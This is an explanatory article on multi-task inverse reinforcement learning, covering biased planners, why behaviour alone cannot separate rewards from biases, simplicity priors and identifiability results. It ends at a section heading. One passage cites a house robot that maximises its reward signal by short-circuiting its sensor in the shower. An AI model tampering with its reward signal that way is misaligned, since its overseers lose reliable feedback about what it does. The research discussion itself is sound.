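# Inverse reinforcement learning across several tasks with one shared, possibly biased planner

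## Rewards, planners and tasks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives situations and actions a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Some users of IRL only want a machine that imitates an expert well, so the recovered reward need not match what the expert values. Others want to learn a particular person's preferences so that a machine can help that person. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this second use preference elicitation, and it requires a recovered reward as close as possible to the person's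 real preferences.

People complicate the matter by pursuing their goals imperfectly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects the writing to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumes that the student chose well must conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it. A better explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, but the observer has to know that this was the mistake. An observer who instead blames an excessive taste for short-term pleasures may conclude that the student enjoyed the long nights of writing, and a machine that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

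The same student also prepares talks and catches trains. The goals change from task to task, but the habit of underestimating how long things take presumably stays. Shah and colleagues asked whether an observer can use this consistency to learn from many tasks how a person plans, mistakes included, and then infer what the person wanted in each one.

### World models, rewards and policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the person is in a state s, takes an action a, and arrives in a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. Shah and colleagues split this process into a world model and a reward function. The *world model* w = ⟨S, A, T, H⟩ contains the set of states S, the set of actions A, the transition probabilities T and the horizon H, which is the number of steps that planning covers. The *reward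 function* r assigns each state, or each pair of state and action, a number that represents how much the person wants it. A world model and a reward function together make a *task*, written (w, r). The split separates what an observer can easily learn, such as a map of the building, from the reward function, which is hidden.

The *demonstrator* is the person or simulated agent whose behaviour the observer watches. The demonstrator's *policy* π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. With enough observations, the observer can estimate the policy by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state.

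To connect rewards with policies one needs a measure of how good an action is in the long run. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the total reward that the person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: a reward one step later has γ times the weight of the same reward now, a reward two steps later γ² times. The Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

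Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation, averaged over where the action may lead. An algorithm called value iteration solves the equation by setting every Q-value to zero and then applying the right-hand side over and over. After h rounds the values take account of the next h rewards.

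### Optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators

Getting from π back to r requires a hypothesis about how r gave rise to π. The simplest hypothesis is that the demonstrator is optimal and always takes an action with the highest Q-value. It is brittle, since it gives probability zero to any slip, and real people slip. Most IRL methods therefore assume a *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator, who chooses actions with probability

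π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ).

The *noise level* λ says how random the choice is. If one action has a Q-value of 1 and the only alternative a value of 0, a demonstrator with λ = 1 takes the better action 73 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 0.1 practically always. At λ = 10 the choice is close to a coin toss. (Many papers use the reciprocal, β = 1/λ, and call it the rationality coefficient.)

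Rohin Shah said in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) that a model of the demonstrator must give every action a decent probability and make better actions likelier, and that Boltzmann rationality is a reasonable way to do both. But it handles repeated mistakes badly. Shah said that, under the Boltzmann model, making the same mistake every time is like tossing a coin on each occasion and always getting tails. That is so improbable that the inferred explanation is instead that the person wanted the outcome. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a smoker who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

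*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the planning that an inference method assumes and the planning that the demonstrator does. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which treating a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy sometimes gave worse estimates than ignoring the behaviour.

### The planner and the multi-task problem

The *planner* D is the function that turns a world model and a reward function into a policy,

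D: (w, r) → π.

Optimal planning is one such function, and Boltzmann-rational planning with a given λ is another. A *bias* is a systematic rather than random departure of D from optimal planning. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the word "bias" can refer to formal objects of very different types. The planner includes all of them, so a false belief about the world, a short attention span and a weakness for temptation all become features of one function. Impatience is also part of the planner, because γ appears in neither w nor r.

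A *decomposition* of an observed policy is any planner and reward function that together produce it. The student's missed deadline has at least two decompositions: the student loves late nights and plans well, or wants to finish on time but is subject to the planning fallacy.

The multi-task problem can now be put in one line. An observer knows the world models w₁, …, w_N of N tasks and the demonstrator's policy in each,

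πᵢ = D(wᵢ, rᵢ) for i = 1, …, N,

and must recover every rᵢ. The planner D is unknown, but it carries no index, because it is common to all the tasks. Whether the observer can succeed is a question of what is *identifiable*, that is, what unlimited data would determine, given the stated assumptions, up to differences that one can name. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no optimal choice, so behaviour cannot reveal the scale of an optimal planner's rewards.

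The missing index reflects Shah and colleagues' assumption that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They concede that this assumption is strong. A person may well plan in the same way across variations of a single task, but people use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task, and these bring different biases.

The assumption also has a logical gap. A function may return anything for any input, so a "single" planner could contain a separate rule for each environment, such as one for when the ball lies on the vase and another for when it does not. Shah told Filan that he could not formally define "the same" planner, and that the idea depends on the planner being simple or reasonable. He compared this to the problem of induction, where only a preference for simple hypotheses rules out the sun switching off tomorrow. The comparison seems fair,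 but it means that the tasks constrain D only in combination with some limit on how complicated D may be.

Even a simple shared planner leaves too much undetermined, so Shah and colleagues add one of two further assumptions. One is that the observer has some *known-reward tasks*, where the observer already knows what the demonstrator wants and can watch how the demonstrator pursues it. The other is a *near-optimality assumption*, that the demonstrator's planner is close to optimal.

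### Five biases on one grid

Shah and colleagues simulated five biases, and a grid with two lanes can show how each one affects behaviour. A person starts at one end of the grid and can eat at a restaurant, for a reward of 10, or at a kiosk, for a reward of 4. The trip ends with the meal. The upper lane reaches the restaurant in 8 moves. After the first three, it passes an opening, and the kiosk is one move from there. The lower lane takes 10 moves and doesn't pass the kiosk. A hedge separates the lanes except at their ends. The last three moves of the upper lane may be icy. If they are, the person has a probability p on each of those moves of sliding into a ditch, which ends the trip without a meal.

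With no ice and γ = 0.9, an optimal planner takes the upper lane to the restaurant. That plan is worth 10 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 4.3, compared with 3.5 for the lower lane and 2.6 for the kiosk.

*Hyperbolic discounting* replaces the weight γᵈ of a reward at delay d with 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. This curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, so preferences can reverse as time passes. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 after 31 days is worth more than $100 after 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). On day 30, however, $100 immediately is worth more than $110 a day later (100 against 55). Skalse and Abate note that exponential discounting is the only form that never produces such reversals. A hyperbolic discounter who plans ahead must therefore predict the choices of a future self with different preferences.

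A *naive* discounter assumes that the future self will agree with the present one. On the grid without ice, and with k = 1, the restaurant is worth 10/9 ≈ 1.11 at the start and the kiosk 4/5 = 0.8, so the person sets out for the restaurant by the upper lane. At the opening, the kiosk is one move away and worth 4/2 = 2, while the restaurant is five moves away and worth 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so the person goes to the kiosk instead. A *sophisticated* discounter has the same preferences but predicts this switch. Since the upper lane would end at the kiosk, it is worth only 0.8. The lower lane doesn't pass the kiosk and is worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91, so the sophisticated discounter takes that longer route. Evans and colleagues give a similar example, in which one walker heads for a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop, while another makes a detour to avoid the doughnuts.

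*Myopia* means planning with too short a view. In one version, the planner looks only h steps ahead. With h = 5, the plan doesn't reach the restaurant, so the person walks straight to the kiosk. In another version, the planner uses a lower γ. At γ = 0.7, the kiosk is worth 0.96 and the restaurant 0.58. A low γ is a mistake only relative to some standard of patience, and Chan and colleagues use the environment's discount rate as that standard.

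The last two biases affect the planner's beliefs about transition probabilities. Chan and colleagues model overconfidence by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. With n = 2, the planner believes that a 10 per cent chance of sliding is only 1.2 per cent. The lower lane takes two extra moves, so at γ = 0.9 the ice is worth risking only if the chance of getting across exceeds 0.9² = 0.81. The true chance is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so an optimal planner avoids the ice. The *overconfident* planner estimates the chance at 0.96 and crosses. An *underconfident* planner has n below 1. If the true chance of sliding is 2 per cent, an optimal planner crosses, but a planner with n = ½ believes the chance is 12.5 per cent per move and goes round.

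| Planner | Path | What an observer who assumes optimal planning would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic | Upper lane, then the kiosk | The kiosk is worth at least 6.6 |
| Myopic | Upper lane, then the kiosk | The kiosk is worth at least 6.6 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | Lower lane | Something on the upper lane repels the person |
| Underconfident (2 per cent ice) | Lower lane | Something on the upper lane repels the person |
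| Overconfident (10 per cent ice) | Upper lane, across the ice | Something there attracts the person, perhaps even the ditch |

Each inference in the last column is wrong, even though it fits the path perfectly. Some planners in the table also take the same path as each other. Moving the kiosk to four moves behind the start would distinguish the naive discounter, who would now reach the restaurant, from the myopic planner, who would still go to the kiosk. It would not distinguish the myopic planner from someone who prefers the kiosk.

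Shah and colleagues use larger grids, where some squares carry negative rewards and any move can fail and push the agent sideways. Their agents behave much as they do on the two lanes, though the sophisticated one accepts a more dangerous path as well as a longer one to get past the small reward. They built the five agents by altering value iteration or the transition probabilities it uses, and made a second version of each with Boltzmann noise added. They offer the five only as illustrations. If anyone had a complete list of human biases, using it would be better than learning a planner from data.

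Different biases can also push an estimate in opposite directions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) used grids with lava to avoid, a waypoint worth 1, and a more distant goal worth an unknown amount θ greater than 1. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going astray. Demonstrators who underestimated that chance passed up a safe, nearby waypoint for the goal, which makes θ look larger than it is. Myopic demonstrators favoured the waypoint, which makes θ look smaller.

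### Other problems with the same name

"Multi-task inverse reinforcement learning" covers several problems, which differ in what stays constant across demonstrations. In the problem Shah and colleagues study, the planner stays constant and the rewards may differ in any way.

Other settings keep the reward fixed. Several experts may pursue the same goal, each with their own planner, so that πᵢ = Dᵢ(w, r). Or one agent may pursue the same goal in several environments, so that πᵢ = D(wᵢ, r). Skalse and Abate cite Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who showed in 2021 how evidence from multiple environments reduces the ambiguity about a single reward when the observer knows the form of the planner.

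Other work lets the rewards vary but ties them to one another. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, assume the reward functions of all demonstrations come from one unknown distribution, so each demonstration gives some information about the others. The demonstrations may come from one expert with different tasks or from different experts with the same task. In one version of their model, the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with an unknown noise level. In another, the observer has a prior belief about how far the behaviour falls short of optimal. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, consider an expert who switches between several ways of doing a job. In their simulation, a robot sorts onions on a processing line and has more than one method of finding and removing the blemished ones. The algorithm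 clusters the demonstrations and learns a reward function for each cluster.

Relating the rewards through a common distribution makes better use of scarce demonstrations, but it does not reveal a bias in the planner. A mistake made in every demonstration would appear in that distribution as a shared preference.

### What a policy leaves out

Copying the estimated policies πᵢ without inferring r or D fails once the environment changes, because a policy specifies actions only for the states of its own world model. Hong and colleagues give this as their reason for inferring a reward, since one may not know in advance which environment the machine will have to act in. Copying also reproduces mistakes, so a machine that imitated the student would start the next paper too late.

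Suppose a machine has watched the person on the two-lane grid walk to the kiosk, and must now choose a route for that person through an unfamiliar town. If the person is a naive discounter, the route should lead to a restaurant and avoid streets with snack bars, but if the person prefers snacks, it should lead to a snack bar. Both hypotheses predict the observed walk equally well, so the machine can't tell from that walk which route to choose.

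With the right planner D, the machine can look for the reward function r that satisfies π = D(w, r) and use it in the new world model w′. The policy D(w′, r) is what the person would do in the town unaided, while an optimal plan for (w′, r) is what would serve the person best. The difference between them is the bias, and nobody can compute it or correct for it in a new task without knowing D. But the observations constrain D and r only jointly. According to Shah and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy.

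## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a reward from a bias

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2015 post that more data would not solve the problem. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the human wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, and still very hard when the human makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

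Christiano's reason was that predictive accuracy is the wrong criterion. To do more than imitate a person, a machine needs a model of the person's errors, which he called "the main affair". Such a model cannot be tested against the lookup table, because every model that reproduces the table predicts equally well. He granted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city.

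*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises this worry as theorems. It fixes a single world model and assumes that the observer knows both this model and the policy π perfectly. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the policy is deterministic. Because the world model is fixed, the planner D(w, r) depends only on the reward function and can be written D(r).

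### Any reward fits some planner

By their Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function r, there is a planner D with D(r) = π. Also, for every planner D and every policy π that D can produce, there is a reward function r with D(r) = π.

To prove the first half, let D be the function that returns π for every reward function. Then D(r) = π for any r. The second half only restates what it means for D to be able to produce π. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even with a complete record of behaviour.

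The planner in this proof returns the same policy for every reward function. Requiring a planner's output to depend on the reward would exclude very little, because a planner D could return the optimal policy for every reward function except r and still satisfy D(r) = π.

Amin and Singh distinguish two better-known ambiguities in IRL in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The first, representational unidentifiability, is harmless and covers rescaling the rewards, such as doubling them all, and adding a constant. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when the environment doesn't let an agent reveal some preference, and observing the agent in more environments can remove this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third, which comes from not knowing the planner, and point out that watching the person in many tasks need not remove it.

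### Five decompositions of one smoker

A world with two states is enough to show the rival decompositions. Evans and colleagues describe a smoker who wants to quit. Suppose this smoker is either craving or calm, and in each state can smoke or abstain. The smoker's policy π is to always smoke when craving and always abstain when calm.

In a sensible decomposition (D\*, r\*), the smoker would rather abstain in both states but gives in to temptation. The reward r\* is 1 for abstaining and 0 for smoking. The planner D\* takes the higher-reward action when the smoker is calm, and smokes during a craving whatever the reward.

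Armstrong and Mindermann build three other decompositions directly from π and call them degenerate:

- The *indifferent* planner D_π returns π for every reward function. They pair it with a reward of zero everywhere.
- The *greedy* planner D_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They pair it with the reward function r_π, which gives 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.
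- The *anti-greedy* planner −D_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. They pair it with −r_π.

For any planner D, the planner −D responds to each reward function as D would respond to its negative, so (−D)(r) = D(−r). Applying −D to −r gives D(−(−r)) = D(r). Every decomposition (D, r) therefore has a counterpart (−D, −r) that produces the same behaviour from the opposite reward function.

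| Decomposition | Reward for smoking / abstaining when craving | Reward for smoking / abstaining when calm | What a helper who trusted it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible (D\*, r\*) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Help the smoker to abstain |
| Indifferent (D_π, 0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything at all |
| Greedy (D_g, r_π) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Leave the smoker's habits as they are |
| Anti-greedy (−D_g, −r_π) | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Withhold cigarettes during a craving and press them on the smoker afterwards |
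| Negated sensible (−D\*, −r\*) | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | Help the smoker to smoke all the time |

All five rows reproduce π exactly. In the last row, the smoker loves cigarettes but mistakenly chooses the worse action whenever calm. The indifferent row also has a counterpart in ordinary IRL, because a person who wants nothing behaves optimally whatever they do. Amin and Singh find that the zero reward is consistent with any policy of an optimal agent. The negated row arises only when the planner is unknown.

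### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no policy is tolerable under all the candidate reward functions, so a cautious helper cannot rely on such a policy to limit the harm from a wrong one. They take this result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*.

Everitt and colleagues study a machine that receives a reward signal which some unknown process may have corrupted. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that it gets the maximum signal by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. Staying in the shower is a bad choice if the shower signal is false, but baking cakes is a bad choice if the cake signal is the false one. When this problem is carried over to IRL, the observed policy corresponds to the corrupted signal, and the unknown planner to the process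 that corrupts it.

The measure of failure is *regret*, the gap between the best attainable value and the value that a policy achieves. Write V(π′, r) for the total reward that a helper can expect from following policy π′ if the person's reward function is r. The regret is then

Reg(π′, r) = max V(π″, r) − V(π′, r),

where the maximum runs over all policies π″. The bound is that for every π′,

max Reg(π′, r) ≥ ½ · max Reg(π″, r),

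where the left-hand maximum runs over reward functions only and the right-hand one over policies π″ as well. However the helper acts, some reward function compatible with the observations makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret that any policy could incur.

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest values that any policy can achieve under r. Under r, the helper's regret is M − V(π′, r). Under −r, every value changes sign, so the best attainable value is −m and the regret is V(π′, r) − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is also the regret of the worst policy under r, choosing the r with the widest range gives the bound. Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so their mirror image is 1 − r, and they mirror the corruption as well so that the machine observes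 the same signal in both cases. For a person with an unknown planner, Theorem 1 shows that r and −r both fit π, so observing π does not distinguish them either.

Suppose a helper must decide whether to buy the smoker cigarettes. Buying is worth either 1 or −1 to the smoker, and not buying is worth the opposite. Always buying has a regret of 0 in one case and 2 in the other. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, half the worst-case regret of always buying. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem about the share of attainable value that a policy loses. In its two-state illustration, one state is worth 1 and the other 0. A machine with no information about which is which can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value in either case.

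These worst-case results don't establish how likely the mirror-image reward is, so an observer with good reason to dismiss it can ignore the bound. NeurIPS accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018 and published the referees' reports on the submitted version. One referee thought the regret theorem added little to that of Everitt and colleagues and advised more emphasis on the simplicity argument. Another remarked that IRL methods perform well enough in practice even without a guarantee that they find the true reward.

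Good performance is some reassurance about a machine that imitates experts, but less about one that optimises hard. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a railway junction with four possible switch settings, one of which makes two trains collide. The machine's values match the humans' for three of the settings, but it gives the collision the highest value, so optimising its values causes the crash despite 75 per cent agreement. They prove that, in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic value function of this kind exists that misjudges only one state. Like the regret bound, the theorem shows what is possible but not how often it happens.

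### Choosing the simplest decomposition

Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why choosing the simplest pair (D, r) that yields π does not solve this problem. A preference for simple hypotheses is usually the remedy for "no free lunch" theorems of this sort, and it also deals with the problem of induction.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs x. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a million random digits need a program about as long as the string. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight that shrinks with its complexity, commonly halving with each additional bit.

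A program that contains any decomposition (D, r) of π can apply D to r and obtain π. A few more lines of code then turn π into the indifferent planner ("return π, whatever the reward") or the reward function r_π ("return 1 if the action is the one in π, otherwise 0"). The greedy planner is a loop that finds the largest number. A short additional program is therefore enough to turn any decomposition into any of the three degenerate ones, or to negate both its parts.

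Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these four conversions raises the complexity of any pair by more than c bits. In a c-reasonable language, Proposition 7 follows at once. Let (D, r) be the simplest decomposition of π, whatever it may be. Converting it into the indifferent pair costs at most c bits, so

K(D_π, 0) ≤ K(D, r) + c.

No decomposition is simpler than (D, r), so the indifferent pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest decomposition. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

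Proposition 8 shows that if (D\*, r\*) is the sensible decomposition, its negation (−D\*, −r\*) takes at most c bits more to describe. Negating it again restores the original, so it also takes at most c bits less. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot reliably distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. A small difference in length could still strongly favour one sign, since under a prior that halves with every bit, ten extra bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less likely. But the correct sign need not have the shorter program. Control engineers routinely write "minimise the cost" where others write "maximise the reward", and neither is obviously simpler.

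The argument depends on the choice of language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their claim is false in some languages. For example, a language could encode the sensible pair as the single symbol 0 and give all other pairs extremely long codes. For any two general-purpose languages, the complexities differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. What makes a language "reasonable" is an open problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the intuition that c is small in ordinary ones. One NeurIPS referee objected to a similar constant in the submitted version, because the results mean little if it is large.

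However, designing a language in which the sensible pair is short does not seem to solve the problem, because the designer must already know which pair is sensible. In an ordinary programming language, the conversions take only a few lines, which is negligible next to a complete description of human behaviour.

### The unproved step

The sensible decomposition loses to the degenerate ones only if it is clearly more complex than they are. Propositions 7 and 8 do not establish this, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it only informally, as Conjecture 9. They cannot prove it because "sensible" means "in agreement with human judgements about rationality". Nobody has a formal definition of those judgements, and finding one would already come close to solving the problem.

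Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture. One is that a sensible decomposition contains a lot of detail about mistakes. From D\* and r\* one can compute how much the person loses through bad planning in every state. In the smoker's case, the loss is 1 during a craving and 0 otherwise. The degenerate pairs give trivial answers. The loss is 0 everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and 1 at every step for the anti-greedy pair. A decomposition for a real human would contain far more detail. They mention an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for various goods. A sensible planner would have to reproduce the size of this effect and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

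Another argument is that people judge rationality using assumptions that could have been different, so a decomposition contains information about the judge as well as the person judged. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller, who found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, whose participants disagreed in 1974 about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and have not found one.

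These arguments are weaker than the propositions. The first shows that the sensible pair is complex, but a human policy is also complex, and only the difference in complexity matters. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour runs D\* on r\*. Then the programs for the degenerate pairs would also have to contain D\* and r\*, and the sensible pair would be the simplest. Propositions 7 and 8 are compatible with this possibility.

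The disagreement comes down to a single quantity. Let b be the table of losses that the sensible pair implies for every state. A program for the sensible pair can output both π and b with little extra code, so its length is at least roughly

K(π) + K(b | π),

where K(b | π) is the length of the shortest program that computes b when it already has π. If behaviour determines the losses by some short rule, this second term is small and the conjecture fails. If there is no such rule, the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones by about K(b | π). The long search for a rule is some evidence that none exists, though people have also searched for the laws of physics for a long time without finishing.

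Another objection is that an argument that defeats Occam's razor for preferences might also defeat it for physics. The history of the universe can be divided into initial conditions and laws, and some of these divisions are degenerate too, such as empty initial conditions with a "law" that lists every event. But a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any division that gives the right history, whereas a helper has to separate r from D and maximise r by other means. This reply is incomplete, because physicists also use laws on their own to work out what would have happened under different initial conditions. It does explain why a wrong division matters much more when the hypothesis is about a person's goals.

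The conjecture seems likely to be true. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a messy collection of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If that is right, we have no particular reason to expect the shortest program for the behaviour to divide into a planner and a reward function where a human judge would divide it. One NeurIPS referee first called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, but then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the score. Proposition 8 does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its negated counterpart would be at most c bits more complex.

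### Counting computation time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, so a measure that penalised slow programs might eliminate the pair of the greedy planner and the reward r_π. This planner compares the rewards of all available actions, and it must run π to compute each one. With 1,000 actions, it runs π 1,000 times to reach a decision that π alone would reach in one run.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix. Both add the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward function. One also adds the running time t, and the other adds its logarithm. Neither measure affects the indifferent pair, whose planner doesn't use the reward and runs about as fast as π itself. The logarithmic measure hardly affects the greedy pair either, since a thousandfold increase in running time adds only about ten bits.

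The greedy pair does become complex when the full running time is counted. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's source code. If the planner recognises code of the form "run π and return 1 if the action matches", it runs π once and takes the resulting action. Their proof is only a sketch, and it requires planners that can read code. The main conclusion still holds, though, as long as one degenerate pair remains simple.

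Other fixes restrict how complexity is divided between the planner and the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a simple rule could then split the states into two groups and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler.

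### How people read one another

People routinely infer each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. A friend of the smoker could easily choose among the five rows of the table. If the theorems are right, this ability may seem puzzling.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorems apply to people as well. Behaviour and simplicity do not determine what someone wants, so people who agree about it must share further assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody can learn them from observation alone. The assumptions feel like plain perception to the people who hold them, much as social skills feel easy until someone tries to program them. Agreement does not show that the assumptions are correct, and disagreements between cultures suggest that people share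 them only in part.

Probability theory shows where the assumption has to enter. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | r) = Σ P(π | r, D) · P(D),

where the sum runs over all planners. Without a prior P(D) over planners, the left-hand side has no value, and no amount of behaviour can supply the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

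Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, takes up the same comparison and objects that assuming a normative framework only moves the gap. Someone may choose one option over another out of moral conviction, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri argues that even assuming a utility function lies behind the choice is a normative commitment. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept most of this, since they say openly that the assumptions are normative. They hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough to infer the reward from data.

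Some assumptions let an observer infer more about preferences than others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, the observer can generally infer only the preferred action in each state. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the rates of different mistakes also provide information about the rewards, and the paper bounds the error in the inferred rewards. This stronger assumption is less realistic, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would need to know the exact value of every action. Shah and colleagues point out that even a perfectly optimal demonstrator's behaviour is consistent with minimising −r\*, which is one reason they assume near-optimality.

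An observer might also examine how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but either would lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show which goal she had, because one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour.

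This works only if the variable called "cards" in the code really refers to the cards. A brain has no such labels, so the observer would have to work out what each pattern of activity stands for. In practice, the observer would watch Alice in other games, for instance when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would normally reveal what she wants, but they add that it would do so only because anyone who interprets a human's behaviour already makes many normative assumptions.

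## What observing several tasks can and cannot identify

Watching Alice play other games helps an observer only if those games have something in common with the first hand. She might plan the same way in all of them, want the same thing in all of them, or both, and how much the observer can learn differs greatly between these cases. The analysis is easiest when the observer already knows how she plans.

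### A known planner in one world

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a demonstrator who maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy for such a demonstrator is a form of Boltzmann rationality,

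π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and it replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation, so that Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that the policy contains no information about V. If every action has positive probability, one can choose any function v of the states, and the reward function

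r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes π the best policy and v its value function. To prove this, let g be the true value function under this reward minus v. In the state where g is smallest, the Bellman equation implies g ≥ γg, so g is not negative there. In the state where g is largest, it implies g ≤ γg, so g is not positive there. Hence g is zero everywhere.

A count of unknowns agrees with the theorem. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The n missing numbers are the values v(s).

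Suppose a house has a kitchen and a study, and at each step a person either stays or crosses to the other room. The person does each half the time in both rooms. The observer knows that λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. Two of the many reward functions that fit are:

| Room and action | Reward if v = 0 in both rooms | Reward if v = 0 in the kitchen and 2 in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
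| Kitchen, cross | −0.69 | −1.69 |
| Study, stay | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Study, cross | −0.69 | 1.31 |

In the middle column, the person doesn't care where they are or what they do. In the last column, the person likes the study, dislikes the walk there just enough to cancel that out, and enjoys the walk back. The behaviour is identical because a Q-value is the immediate reward plus the value of later rewards, and the policy depends only on the total.

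IRL methods have to choose a value function v. Cao and colleagues observe that the popular maximum-entropy methods in effect treat v as constant, and so implicitly assume that the demonstrator ignores the future.

### The same reward in a second world

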